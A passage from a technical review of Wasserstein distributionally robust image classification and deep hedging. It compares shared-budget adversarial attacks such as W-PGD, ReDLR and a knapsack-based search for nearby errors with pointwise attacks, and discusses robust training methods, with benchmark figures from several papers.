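where $D_N$ measures how varied the losses are that the network can produce as its parameters change. No power of $\varepsilon$ grows with the number of pixels. With $\beta = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 50,000 images, the probability is 0.00005.

Their proof compares the dual forms of the two problems without measuring the distance between the sample and the true distribution, so it still works when changing labels has infinite cost. The bound also does not contain the budget. Birrell and Shen point out that one earlier result has an error term that grows without bound as the radius shrinks, and that others do not converge at a fixed radius even with unlimited data. For the pointwise attacker of PGD, robust training does not increase the complexity term, because if two losses differ by at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere, their maxima over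 the same set of permitted moves also differ by at most $\varepsilon$.

The remaining problem is the size of the network. Standard estimates of the complexity term grow like $\sqrt{d/N}$ for $d$ parameters and $N$ training samples, and so does the radius in the simplest of Gao's bounds that cover all parameters at once. A WideResNet-28-10 has about 36 million parameters, so with 50,000 images $\sqrt{d/N}$ is about 27, and the resulting bound is far larger than the largest possible loss. Gao's sharper bounds do not depend on the number of parameters, but they require the family of losses to be simple in another sense.

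The difficulty disappears if the network is fixed before the test images are drawn. In the pointwise model, the network either classifies a test image correctly after every permitted move or does not, so adversarial accuracy is an average of ones and zeros. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 10,000 independent test images, there is a 95% probability that the true adversarial accuracy is at most 1.2 percentage points below the one on the test set, for any number of pixels or parameters. For finite $p$, the same argument works with a bounded loss and a dual penalty $\lambda$ chosen in advance, because the dual bound is then also an average of one bounded number per image. In both cases, the hard part is finding a guaranteed bound, for each test image, on the damage an attacker can do.

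## Experiments attacking trained image classifiers

Guaranteed bounds on how much an attack can harm the classification of each image are hard to obtain for large networks. Most evidence about their robustness therefore comes from actual attacks, which give only upper bounds on adversarial accuracy.

Bai and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench, about 60 for the $l_\infty$ norm and 20 for the $l_2$ norm, using all 10,000 test images. For the pointwise attacker ($p = \infty$), they used RobustBench's listed AutoAttack accuracies at budgets of 8/255 in $l_\infty$ and 1/2 in $l_2$, and ran 50 steps of PGD at smaller budgets. For the attacker with a shared budget ($p = 2$), they ran 50 steps of W-PGD.

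### Which loss to maximize

An attacker wants errors, but the number of errors is a step function with no useful gradient, so gradient attacks maximize some other loss instead. Let $z_1, \dots, z_m$ be the network's scores for the $m$ classes, and $z_{(1)} \ge z_{(2)} \ge z_{(3)}$ the three highest. Two common choices are the cross-entropy loss (CE) and the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which Croce and Hein introduced with AutoAttack:

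$$\mathrm{CE} = -\log \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}, \qquad \mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{k \ne y} z_k}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

CE is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the true label. DLR is negative when the true label has the highest score and positive when another label does. Multiplying all scores by a positive constant leaves DLR unchanged, so high confidence alone does not weaken the attack.

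Both losses can keep rising after the network misclassifies an image. This doesn't weaken the attack in the pointwise model, because each image has its own perturbation budget that can't be used on other images. When the images share a budget, however, anything the attacker uses on an already misclassified image leaves less for the others.

With two classes, cross-entropy (CE) is the logistic loss. For this loss, the one-step attack at $p = 2$ moved an image with margin −3 about 20 times as far as an image with margin 3.

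Bai and colleagues argue that an effective attack should do the opposite, leaving misclassified images alone and moving images far from the decision boundary more aggressively. Their ReDLR loss therefore cuts DLR off at zero:

$$\mathrm{ReDLR} = \min(\mathrm{DLR}, 0).$$

A misclassified image then has a gradient of zero, so the remaining images receive the next step's whole length.

The average accuracies after each attack were:

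| Budget | AutoAttack, $p = \infty$ | W-PGD with CE, $p = 2$ | W-PGD with DLR, $p = 2$ | W-PGD with ReDLR, $p = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 in $l_\infty$ | 57.66% | 61.32% | 79.00% | 45.46% |
| 1/2 in $l_2$ | 75.78% | 74.62% | 78.69% | 61.69% |

An attacker at $p = 2$ could submit the AutoAttack images, which also lie in the $W_2$ ball, and reduce the accuracy of the $l_\infty$ networks to 57.66%. The figures of 61.32% and 79.00% are therefore valid but loose upper bounds on adversarial accuracy. The attacker used the extra freedom to raise the loss in places where this caused no new errors.

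W-PGD with DLR did especially badly, lowering the average accuracy of the $l_\infty$ networks by only about 8 points from about 87% on clean images. A likely reason is DLR's denominator, which shrinks as the top three scores draw together. For a correctly classified image, DLR lies between −1 and 0, so the attacker gains at most 1 by bringing the image to the decision boundary. The loss has no upper limit for a misclassified image whose true label is not among the top three. If the top three scores are 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8 and the true label scores 0, for example, DLR is 10. A few such images can have enormous gradients and take up most of the shared budget. CE is less prone to this because its derivative with respect to any one score is never larger than 1.

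### Results for individual networks

With ReDLR, average accuracy at $p = 2$ is 12 to 14 points lower than under AutoAttack, but the difference varies widely between networks. Accuracy falls from 51.56% to 29.66% at 8/255 for the network labelled Chen2020Adversarial, but only from 62.79% to 56.67% for a ResNeSt-152 from Sehwag and co-authors.

The ranking of the networks also changes. A WideResNet-70-16 that Wang and co-authors trained in 2023 has a pointwise accuracy of 70.69%, compared with 66.11% for one that Gowal and co-authors trained in 2021. Under W-PGD, the older network has the higher accuracy, 59.34% to 55.17%. This could mean that the choice of threat model determines which network is more robust, or only that W-PGD came less close to the older network's true adversarial accuracy.

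The published version of the paper adds experiments on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, and on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Bai and colleagues again found lower accuracies at $p = 2$ than at $p = \infty$.

Bai and colleagues also ran a small test of W-PGD against a known answer. They used the Carlini and Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that fools the network on a given image, on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, and it succeeded on every one. The root mean square of the changes was 0.000711 in the $l_\infty$ norm, so a $W_2$ attacker with this budget can fool the network on all 1,000. W-PGD with ReDLR and the same budget fooled it on 934. W-PGD took about 50 minutes and the Carlini and Wagner attack took 4.5 hours, but W-PGD ran on a newer graphics processor.

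W-PGD did well in this test, but the network was easy to attack. A budget of 0.000711 is less than a fifth of one step on the 255-step brightness scale, so this network was far more fragile than the robust networks in the main experiments.

For those robust networks, the paper's own figures show that W-PGD can be much weaker than the best attack. Consider a ResNet-18 from Sehwag and co-authors with a clean accuracy of 84.59%:

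| $l_\infty$ budget | Pointwise attack | W-PGD, $p = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 79.25% | 73.87% |
| 4/255 | 72.74% | 64.73% |
| 8/255 | 55.54% | 46.58% |

The pointwise column implies that moves of at most 2/255 are enough to fool the network on 5.34% of the test images. Another 6.51% need at most 4/255, and a further 17.20% at most 8/255. An attacker could use the smallest sufficient budget for each of these images and leave all others unchanged. In units of 1/255, the root mean square of the moves would be at most

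$$\sqrt{0.0534 \cdot 2^2 + 0.0651 \cdot 4^2 + 0.1720 \cdot 8^2} \approx 3.5.$$

So a $W_2$ budget of 3.5/255 is enough to reduce the accuracy to 55.54%. W-PGD had 4/255 and left it at 64.73%.

### The cheapest errors first

ReDLR stops the attacker from wasting budget on images that are already misclassified, but it doesn't determine which other images to target. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) uses the error count itself as the loss. The worst-case problem for that loss has a simple solution, which the paper credits to Nam Ho-Nguyen and Stephen Wright.

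Let $d_i$ be the distance from image $i$ to the nearest input that the network misclassifies, given the image's true label. If the network already gets the image wrong, $d_i = 0$. An attacker who moves a share $w_i$ of the total probability mass from image $i$ to that input gains $w_i$ in error and spends $w_i d_i^p$. The worst-case error at a budget of $\delta$ is therefore the solution of

$$\max_{w} \sum_i w_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le w_i \le \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \sum_i w_i d_i^p \le \delta^p.$$

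This is a fractional knapsack problem, in which one fills a bag of limited capacity with divisible goods. Every error has the same value, so the attacker starts with those that use the least of the budget and continues until it runs out. At most one image has to be split, with part of its mass moved and the rest left in place.

There is therefore a cutoff distance $t \ge \delta$ such that the attacker moves every image with $d_i < t$ just far enough to cause an error and leaves every image with $d_i > t$ unchanged. Apart from the one image that may be split, adversarial accuracy under a shared budget of $\delta$ equals pointwise adversarial accuracy at budget $t$.

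The gradient rule divides the budget quite differently, since it moves images furthest where the loss is steepest. Take three images, a cat, a dog and a horse, at distances of 1, 3 and 5 from their nearest errors. Suppose the loss rises by 1, 2 and 4 per unit of movement until the image reaches the decision boundary, and is flat beyond it. With $p = 2$ and $\delta = 2$, the squared moves may add up to $3 \cdot 2^2 = 12$:

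| Attack | Cat | Dog | Horse | Average added loss | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4.33 | 1 |
| W-PGD | 0.76 | 1.51 | 3.02 | 5.29 | 0 |
| Cheapest errors first | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2.33 | 2 |

W-PGD uses three quarters of the squared budget on the horse, but leaves it far from the boundary and the cat just short of it. No image reaches the boundary, so cutting off the loss there makes no difference. The attack that moves the images nearest the boundary first misclassifies the cat with 1 unit of the squared budget and the dog with 9. The remaining 2 units can move 8% of the horse's probability mass a distance of 5, which brings the worst-case error to 2.08 out of 3, or 69%.

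In this example, W-PGD fools the network on none of the three images, even though its added loss of 5.29 is the exact maximum over the Wasserstein ball. A perfect optimizer of this loss would not fool the network either, so more steps or random restarts can't help.

### When the worst-case loss ranks classifiers wrongly

The same mismatch affects comparisons between networks. Le and colleagues prove two theorems showing that, for the usual losses, a network with a lower worst-case loss than another need not have a lower worst-case error, even when one can compute the worst case exactly. Both theorems hold for every $p$ from 1 to infinity, so they also apply to the pointwise model.

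According to their first theorem, a loss ranks every pair of classifiers in the same order as the classification error, on every finite data set and at every positive radius, if and only if it has the form

$$\ell(y, z) = b_y + a \cdot \mathbf{1}\{\text{the scores } z \text{ are wrong for label } y\}, \qquad a > 0.$$

The constants $b_y$ may depend on the label but not on the scores. Losses of this form work because the attacker cannot change labels, so the $b_y$ contribute the same amount for every classifier, and the rest is a multiple of the error.

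For the converse, suppose the loss distinguishes between two correct answers, as CE does between a confident one and a hesitant one. One classifier might be correct on 90% of the data with a loss of 0.01 and wrong on the other 10% with a loss of 1, for an average loss of 0.109. A second classifier is correct on all the data but gives the true label a probability of only 0.6, so its loss is 0.51, almost five times as high. To extend this to an attacker with a positive budget, Le and colleagues place the data points far apart and keep the scores constant in a large region around each point, so that the attacker can hardly change anything.

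The second theorem shows how much worst-case loss and worst-case error can disagree. It applies to any loss for which the best correct answer has a lower loss than the best wrong one, but some correct answers have losses as high as the best wrong one, or arbitrarily close to it. The CE, DLR, ReDLR, logistic, exponential and hinge losses all qualify. For any such loss and any positive radius, one can choose a data set and two classifiers so that the first classifier has a worst-case error of zero and the second has a worst-case error as close to 100% as desired, but the second has the lower worst-case loss.

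The construction uses ten classes, $p = 2$, the CE loss and a data set of one image. One classifier is correct and almost certain everywhere except at one point, at a distance of $\delta/\sqrt{0.99}$ from the image, where the true label ties with one rival, which Le and colleagues count as an error. The attacker can move at most 99% of the mass to that point, so the worst-case error is 99%, but the worst-case loss is only about $0.99 \log 2 = 0.69$. The other classifier gives the true label a probability slightly above 10% everywhere and each rival slightly less. It never makes an error, but its loss is about $\log 10 = 2.30$.

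The theorems apply to arbitrary functions as classifiers, including ones that no training method would produce, such as a classifier with a single bad point. They therefore rule out a general guarantee but don't establish how often real networks are ranked in the wrong order. To examine this, Le and colleagues compared the ResNet-18 above with eight other trained networks, maximizing error and CE over the same altered images. One of the eight had both higher accuracy and higher CE loss than the ResNet-18 at $p = 1$, 2 and $\infty$. They also found single photographs on which the two losses disagree completely, but they had selected them to show such disagreement.

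### A search followed by a linear program

Attacking the error count directly requires the distances $d_i$. These are hard to compute exactly for a deep network, but the distance from image $i$ to any nearby misclassified input is an upper bound on $d_i$. Le and colleagues' method, Wasserstein distributional attacks, first collects such inputs and then sets how much probability mass to send to each.

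In the search stage, the algorithm picks the highest-scoring rival labels for each correctly classified image (three on CIFAR-10, five on CIFAR-100 and ten on ImageNet). For each rival $j$, it moves the image in the direction that increases the score difference $z_j - z_y$ fastest, in up to 16 steps of length $\delta/4$. Once a step causes an error, it halves the interval between the last correct input and the first wrong one eight times to get close to the decision boundary. It keeps the error nearest the original image across all rivals. The search uses only the direction of the gradients, so the steepness of the loss does not affect how far the image moves.

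The second stage is a linear program. Let $k$ run over the candidates for image $i$, including the unaltered image, and let $d_{ik}$ be the distance to candidate $k$ and $\ell_{ik}$ the loss there. The program chooses the masses $w_{ik} \ge 0$ to solve

$$\max_w \sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\,\ell_{ik} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k w_{ik} = \frac{1}{n} \text{ for each } i, \qquad \sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\,d_{ik}^p \le \delta^p.$$

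If $\ell$ counts errors, only the nearest misclassified candidate for each image matters, and the program becomes the knapsack problem with estimated distances. The solution needs at most $n + 1$ different images. At $p = \infty$ the images share no budget, so the solution is the worst candidate within $\delta$ of each image.

The linear program can also use candidates from other attacks. Le and colleagues ran several standard attacks at budgets of $\delta$ and $4\delta$, then used 12 rounds of bisection to move each successful result back towards its original. An attack constrained only by its budget can move an image further past the decision boundary than necessary, and bisection recovers the unneeded budget. Bisection lowered the average accuracy by 3 to 20 points at $p = 1$ and $p = 2$, depending on the attack and the data set.

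For the ResNet-18, the accuracies at a budget of 8/255 in the $l_\infty$ norm were:

| Source of the candidates | $p = 1$ | $p = 2$ | $p = \infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 18.93% | 34.96% | 55.54% |
| W-PGD | 18.39% | 31.42% | 62.28% |
| Search for nearby errors | 12.89% | 25.19% | 58.54% |

Without the linear program, W-PGD leaves an accuracy of 46.71% at $p = 2$ in a new run; Bai's group had reported 46.58% for the same attack. Adding the linear program lowers the accuracy to 31.42%. Reweighting accounts for only part of this drop, because the linear program could also use the W-PGD images found at four times the budget and the bisected images. The search for nearby errors lowers the accuracy further, to 25.19%.

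At $p = \infty$ the search does worse than AutoAttack, 58.54% against 55.54%, so it is not a stronger attack in general. It does better under a shared budget because it finds errors that need only small perturbations, whereas AutoAttack searches for any error within a fixed distance. On this network the search takes 4 minutes, against 104 for AutoAttack.

### Results on 18 networks

Le and colleagues repeated the comparison on ten networks for CIFAR-10, four for CIFAR-100 and four for ImageNet, with budgets of 8/255 on the CIFAR data sets and 4/255 on ImageNet, all in the $l_\infty$ norm. At $p = 2$ the average accuracies were:

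| Data set | W-PGD alone | W-PGD candidates, linear program | Minimum-margin candidates, linear program | Nearby errors, linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45.6% | 33.6% | 36.9% | 29.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.2% | 14.2% | 13.5% | 9.1% |
| ImageNet | 35.1% | 25.1% | 24.5% | 17.7% |

The minimum-margin attack, introduced in 2022, maximizes the difference between another label's score and the true label's. The search for nearby errors gave the lowest accuracy on all 18 networks at $p = 2$, counting a tie on a CIFAR-10 network without adversarial training, where every attack reached 0%. The most accurate CIFAR-10 network under this attack, a WideResNet-94-16, classifies 93.68% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy falls to 73.82% under the pointwise minimum-margin attack, 58.72% under W-PGD alone and 42.57% under the search with the linear program.

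At $p = 1$, the search did not always give the stronger attack. On a CIFAR-100 ResNet-18, it reduced accuracy to 2.03%, while the W-PGD candidates reduced it to 0.00%. One likely reason is that the search stops at a distance of $4\delta$, whereas W-PGD can move single images further. If the search finds no error within that distance, it returns no candidate, and the linear program cannot make the network misclassify that image.

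A weak attack can also rank networks incorrectly. The WideResNet-70-16 of Wang and co-authors beats a smaller WideResNet-28-10 by Xu and co-authors under W-PGD alone, 55.57% to 52.38%, but falls behind it under the search with the linear program, 38.32% to 40.76%. This is a reason to doubt rankings at $p = 2$ based on W-PGD, including the reversal between the networks of Wang and Gowal.

The new figures are still upper bounds on the true adversarial accuracy, because the search follows one path per rival label and may miss nearer errors. An attack cannot show how much lower the true accuracy is. With a guaranteed lower bound on each $d_i$, the knapsack formula would give a guaranteed lower bound on adversarial accuracy, since understating the distances cannot reduce the number of errors an attacker can cause. For a linear classifier with two classes, $d_i$ is exactly the score gap divided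 by the dual norm of the gap's gradient. For networks of this size, the lower bounds that are quick to compute are usually far too small.

### Large changes to a few images

One can object that the results at $p = 2$ do not concern adversarial examples in the usual sense, because a shared budget permits visible changes to some images. An error by the network is less surprising when a person can see the change, and a large enough change may make the original label wrong.

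For the ResNet-18, one can estimate how large the changes are. AutoAttack at 8/255 leaves 55.54% of the images correctly classified, and the search with the linear program leaves 25.19%. At least 30.35% of all test images are therefore misclassified after the search even though AutoAttack could not turn them into errors within 8/255. Most of these have presumably moved further than that, but the budget limits their mean squared move, in units of 1/255, to at most $8^2/0.3035 \approx 211$, which gives a root mean square of at most 14.5. No single move exceeds $4\delta$, or 32/255. A change of 14.5/255 is about 6% of the brightness range at every pixel. People may well see it as noise, but they would normally still recognize the object. The objection is thus correct about visibility, but the worry about labels has little force at this budget. That worry has more force at $p = 1$, where long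 moves use less of the budget.

Comparing the two attackers at equal $\delta$ also exaggerates the difference between them. Many images do not need the full pointwise budget of 8/255, and by the earlier calculation a $W_2$ budget of 3.5/255 does the same damage to this network. The drop from $p = \infty$ to $p = 2$ comes partly from larger moves and partly from using budget that the pointwise attack leaves unused. An experimenter who wants to limit visible changes can impose both kinds of budget by removing from the linear program every candidate beyond a chosen distance. Setting both this cap and the shared budget to 8/255 recovers the pointwise model, and higher caps give intermediate cases.

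A different reply is that invisibility matters only if the attack is meant to model a saboteur. The data a network receives in use differ from its test set for many ordinary reasons, and by different amounts for different images, since one camera may be slightly out of focus and another badly so. Bai and colleagues connect the distributional threat model with uncertainty about whether a data set describes reality adequately, and with research on how networks perform on data from a different distribution. On this reading, $\delta$ measures how far the new data are from the test set on average, and the individual differences need not be too small to see.

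This is a reasonable argument for the threat model, but it supports the experiments less well. The attacks change pixels in patterns computed from the network's own gradients, and blur or bad weather would hardly reproduce those patterns. The 25.19% accuracy is therefore a pessimistic bound, perhaps extremely so, on accuracy under natural changes of the same average size. Bai and colleagues leave performance under real shifts to future work, and Le and colleagues did not test it either.

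## Experiments in training against the perturbations

The robust classifiers in these attack experiments were trained against pointwise attacks, and attacks with a shared budget fool them more often. The obvious remedy is to train against shared-budget attacks too. Researchers have used the sensitivity formula to do this for image classifiers and for small networks that hedge financial options.

### Penalizing the sensitivity or moving the data

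In their 2023 paper, Bai and colleagues proposed two training methods but tested neither. The first adds the first-order term to the ordinary loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbf{E}_P[J_\theta(x, y)] + \delta\,\Upsilon_\theta.$$

The second moves every training image by its W-FGSM step and then trains on the moved images as if they were ordinary data.

For small budgets the two methods are nearly the same. Let $\delta T$ be the W-FGSM move, and keep it fixed while the parameters change. The gradient of the loss on the moved images is then

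$$\nabla_\theta \mathbf{E}_P[J_\theta(x + \delta T, y)] = \nabla_\theta \mathbf{E}_P[J_\theta(x, y)] + \delta\,\mathbf{E}_P\big[(\nabla_x\nabla_\theta J)\,T\big] + o(\delta),$$

and the middle term is exactly $\delta\,\nabla_\theta\Upsilon$. Both methods therefore push the parameters in the same direction, up to an error that vanishes faster than $\delta$.

Penalizing the gradient and training on moved images differ in how much computation they need and in how they behave at larger budgets. The penalty requires computing the input gradient and then differentiating its size with respect to the parameters, so a training step takes roughly two to three times as much computation. Moving the images takes one extra forward and backward pass per attack step, so a one-step attack about doubles the computation and a 20-step attack multiplies it by about 21. The penalty depends only on the slope at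 the clean images, so a network can reduce it by making the loss flat at those images and steep just beyond them. Training on moved images makes this harder because it evaluates the loss where the images end up, but it doesn't rule it out, since an image with a gradient of exactly zero never moves.

At $p = 2$, both methods need $\Upsilon$ for the whole training set, which Bai and colleagues would update only once per epoch (one pass through the training data). With $\Upsilon^*$ for the latest value, the gradient of the penalty becomes the gradient of

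$$\frac{\delta}{2\Upsilon^*}\,\mathbf{E}_P\|g\|_s^2.$$

To first order, this amounts to training with a fixed multiplier $\lambda = \Upsilon^*/(2\delta)$ during each epoch, as Sinha's group did. If the sensitivity halves within an epoch, the images move only half as far as the budget allows until the next update of $\Upsilon^*$. The printed gradient of $\Upsilon$ contains the sign vector for every input norm, which is right for $l_\infty$, but for $l_2$ the sign vector should be replaced by the normalized gradient. Bai and colleagues also mention 2022 work by García Trillos and García Trillos on a similar penalty for neural ordinary differential equations, which are networks with continuous depth.

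### TRADES and the unified framework

Robust training often costs accuracy on clean images. TRADES, which Zhang and co-authors introduced in 2019, makes this trade-off explicit:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbf{E}_P\Big[L(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|x' - x\|_r \le \delta} L(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x'))\Big].$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the network's output and $L$ measures how far it is from a label or from another output. The first term penalizes errors on clean images. The second penalizes changes in the output when the image is perturbed, whether or not the original output was correct, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms.

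The second term compares two versions of an image, so it does not fit the ordinary robust problem, in which the loss depends only on the altered data. *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2022) solves this by duplicating the image. Each data point becomes a triple $(x, x, y)$, and the transport cost is infinite for any change to the second copy or to the label. The attacker can therefore alter only the first copy, and the clean image stays available for comparison. With suitable losses, this framework covers PGD training, TRADES and MART. MART gives the comparison term more weight on images for which the network assigns a low probability to the true label.

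One recovers the usual pointwise versions by also making the transport cost infinite for any move longer than $\delta$. No permitted attack can then have an average cost above $\delta$, so the shared budget never binds and its multiplier $\lambda$ can be zero. The problem then reduces to a separate maximization for each image.

For their own training method, Bui and colleagues replace this hard limit with a cost that rises $1/\tau$ times as fast beyond $\delta$, and they adjust the multiplier after every batch:

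$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda - \eta\,\big(\delta - \text{average cost of the attacks in the batch}\big).$$

If the attacks have used less than the budget, $\lambda$ falls and the next attacks move further. This is another way to handle the dependence of $\Upsilon$ on all the data. For $p > 1$, the right multiplier is proportional to $\Upsilon$ when the budget is small, so a running value of $\lambda$ carries information about $\Upsilon$ from one batch to the next.

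However, the method shares the budget among images less than the theory suggests. Its transport cost is the distance itself, which corresponds to $p = 1$, where the sensitivity formula fails. The algorithm also takes signed gradient steps of fixed size, so an image does not move further just because its loss is steeper.

The accuracies under AutoAttack, a pointwise attack, were:

| Data set | PGD training | Unified version | TRADES | Unified version | MART | Unified version |
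|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 88.9% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 92.2% | 90.6% | 92.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 42.5% | 44.8% | 49.1% | 49.9% | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 39.3% | 41.9% | 46.7% | 47.8% | 44.8% | 48.5% |

The unified version is better in all nine comparisons, by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points. This is decent evidence that the training helps against pointwise attacks, but the comparisons don't measure robustness to a shared budget.

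On MNIST, Bui and colleagues trained with a budget of 0.3 and then raised the strength of a PGD attack to 0.4. The accuracy of the TRADES network fell to 0.6%, while that of the unified version was 94.5%. This gap should be read with caution because the soft limit lets training images move beyond 0.3, so the unified network may simply have been trained on stronger attacks. A TRADES network trained at 0.4 would make a fairer comparison. PGD also overstates the unified network's robustness, since the network's accuracy at 0.3 is 96.9% under PGD but 92.2% under AutoAttack.

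### Fine-tuning against a budget shared between batches

Bai and colleagues took up training again in their 2025 paper, with TRADES as the starting point. They replaced the pointwise inner attack with one at $p = 2$, so that the maximum moves outside the average:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{(\mathbf{E}\|x' - x\|_r^2)^{1/2} \le \delta} \; \mathbf{E}\big[L(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta\, L(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x'))\big].$$

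The experiments use the ReDLR loss for the attack and the cross-entropy loss for training. The attack follows the gradient of ReDLR, which is zero on misclassified images, so it uses none of its budget on them.

This split avoids a problem with the sensitivity formula. If the comparison term is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, as in the version of TRADES that Bui and colleagues use, it is never negative and equals zero when $x' = x$, so its gradient at the clean image is zero. Its sensitivity is then also zero, and the formula gives neither a direction nor a way to divide the budget. ReDLR normally has a nonzero gradient on a correctly classified image, so an attack on it can start from the clean data.

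The next problem is how to share a budget when training handles one batch at a time. Bai and colleagues estimate $\Upsilon$ on a 10% sample of the data and give each batch $b$ a budget proportional to its own sensitivity $\Upsilon_b$:

$$\delta_b = \delta\,\frac{\Upsilon_b}{\Upsilon}.$$

At $p = 2$, splitting the data into batches under this rule does not weaken the attack to first order. W-FGSM moves an image in a batch by $\delta_b\|g\|_s/\Upsilon_b$, which equals $\delta\|g\|_s/\Upsilon$, the distance it would move in an attack on the whole data set. For batches of equal size, the mean of $\Upsilon_b^2$ is $\Upsilon^2$, so the mean of $\delta_b^2$ is $\delta^2$ and the batches together use exactly the total budget. If the cat and the dog with gradients 1 and 7 are in separate batches and $\delta = 5$, then $\Upsilon$ is 5 and the batches get budgets of 1 and 7, which are the distances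 the two images would move if they shared one batch.

A sample of 10% is probably large enough. If the squared gradient norms have a standard deviation three times their mean, estimating $\Upsilon$ from 5,000 of the 50,000 training images typically gives an error of only about 2%, which makes every budget too large or too small by the same percentage.

The adjustment may not be worth making, though. With the same spread, random batches of 128 images would have such similar sensitivities that giving every batch the budget $\delta$ would lose less than 1% of the first-order gain. Equal budgets also need no estimate of $\Upsilon$. The adjustment matters more if batches are small or if a few images have extremely steep losses.

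Bai and colleagues fine-tuned five CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench for up to 20 epochs. Accuracy under W-PGD at $p = 2$ rose for all five, by 1.15 to 9.66 percentage points. Accuracy under pointwise attack rose for the two networks originally trained without extra data, but fell by 1.43 to 3.05 points for the other three. Accuracy on clean images fell for all five.

The difference may arise because a network that has already learned from many additional images gains less from the ordinary training set, and fine-tuning on that set undoes some of the earlier training. With five networks, this is only a guess. The results don't support the idea that training against the larger threat model automatically gives robustness against the smaller one, even though the $W_2$ ball contains every pointwise attack with the same $\delta$. The training minimizes the average damage of attacks that divide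 the budget unevenly, and such attacks may leave many images almost unchanged.

### Whether the gains would survive a stronger attack

The measured gains depend heavily on the attack. Bai and colleagues tested the fine-tuned networks with 20 steps of W-PGD, which belongs to the same family as the attack in training. Three of the five networks also appear in the 2023 paper, where Bai and colleagues attacked them with 50 steps. Before any fine-tuning, the accuracies at 8/255 were:

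| Network | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and co-authors (2019) | 42.99% | 40.05% |
| Gowal and co-authors (2020) | 50.99% | 48.51% |
| Wang and co-authors (2023) | 52.14% | 52.03% |

Measured accuracy is up to 2.9 points higher under the weaker attack than under the stronger one, a difference larger than the smallest reported gain. This error would cancel out of the gains if it were the same before and after fine-tuning, but there is no reason to expect that, because fine-tuning changes the network in response to this kind of attack.

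A network can look robust to W-PGD without being so, because the attack shares one budget across images. W-PGD allocates more of that budget to images with steep losses, even when it cannot cause them to be misclassified, as with the horse in the earlier three-image example. Steep losses on a few well-protected images can therefore draw the budget away from vulnerable ones and improve the network's score. Training against W-PGD may favour such a network. Nobody has shown that this happened here, but the test could not have detected it.

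The method Le and colleagues developed to search for nearby errors is much less vulnerable to this trick because it ignores the size of the gradients. On their ten CIFAR-10 networks, average accuracy was 16 points lower under this search than under W-PGD, a larger difference than any gain from fine-tuning.

Running this attack on all five networks before and after fine-tuning, with the same $W_2$ budget, would settle the matter. The candidates should include the altered images from W-PGD and AutoAttack, as well as the images that fooled the other version of the same network, in case fine-tuning has only made errors harder to find by gradient. Le and colleagues mention another attack that could be added, Partial Sinkhorn, which Bertolace and co-authors developed in 2026 for budgets at $p = 1$. The gains are real if the fine-tuned networks keep most of their lead, but if the lead disappears,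 fine-tuning has mainly made W-PGD less effective. Fine-tuning the same networks with ordinary TRADES for as many epochs would show how much of any real gain comes from the shared budget and how much from further training.

The distances to the nearest errors would help to explain the falls in pointwise accuracy. The worst attack with a shared budget uses the nearest errors first, so a network can become more vulnerable to a pointwise budget of 8/255 and still become more robust at $p = 2$. This can happen if the errors within 8/255 become more distant on average or the errors beyond it move further away. The three networks that lost pointwise accuracy should show one of these patterns if their gains are real.

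### Networks that hedge options

The option-hedging experiments of He and colleagues go further by testing the trained networks on new data as well as under attack. The seller of an option owes a payoff that depends on future prices, and reduces the risk by trading the underlying asset until then. In deep hedging, a neural network chooses how much of the asset to hold on each trading date.

The sensitivity formula requires an expected loss, but traders usually care about measures of risk that are not plain averages, such as the conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst share of outcomes. He and colleagues rewrite it as

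$$\rho(Z) = \min_\omega \Big\{\omega + \frac{1}{1 - \alpha}\,\mathbf{E}\big[\max(-Z - \omega, 0)\big]\Big\},$$

where $Z$ is the profit and $1 - \alpha$ the share of bad outcomes. The number $\omega$ becomes one more parameter to train, and what remains is the expectation of a loss.

They use this measure for the Heston model, in which the variance of the price is random. For the Black-Scholes model, which has constant volatility, and for general affine diffusions, a more flexible family, they use the entropic risk measure, which leads to an exponential loss. Their first-order theorem assumes a Lipschitz loss, and an exponential loss is not Lipschitz. The worst-case loss can therefore be infinite at every positive budget, as with the earlier example $J(x) = x^4$. The algorithm never splits the probability mass of a path, so its losses stay finite, but the theorem does not justify it for these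 two models.

For training they use WBPGD, their variant of W-PGD that updates lengths and directions separately. Path $n$ moves by $m_n u_n$, with length $m_n \ge 0$ and every component of the direction $u_n$ between −1 and 1. The derivative of the loss with respect to the length is $\langle g_n, u_n\rangle$. If $u_n$ is the sign vector of the gradient $g_n$, this derivative equals the dual norm of $g_n$, so the first step agrees with W-FGSM. The algorithm takes 20 steps of $\delta/5$ and never changes the price on the first date, which is the same on all paths.

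If the misprint in the paper's projection was also in the code, paths could move several times further than the stated budget, and the paper's values of $\delta$ would be too low. The comparisons on new data would still be valid, because they don't depend on the value reported for $\delta$ in training.

The training loss is the sum of the losses on the attacked paths plus $\alpha$ times the sum on the clean ones (this $\alpha$ is unrelated to the one in the risk measure). He and colleagues choose $\alpha$ from 0, 1 and 10, and $\delta$ from a grid, by testing on a validation set as large as the training set. To study the effect of sample size, they divide 100,000 simulated paths into subsets of 5,000 to 100,000 and train a separate strategy on each. They then measure the hedging loss on a million new paths. For the Heston model the average losses were:

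| Training paths | Ordinary training | Attacks on prices | Attacks on prices and variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 6.21 | 2.96 | 2.86 |
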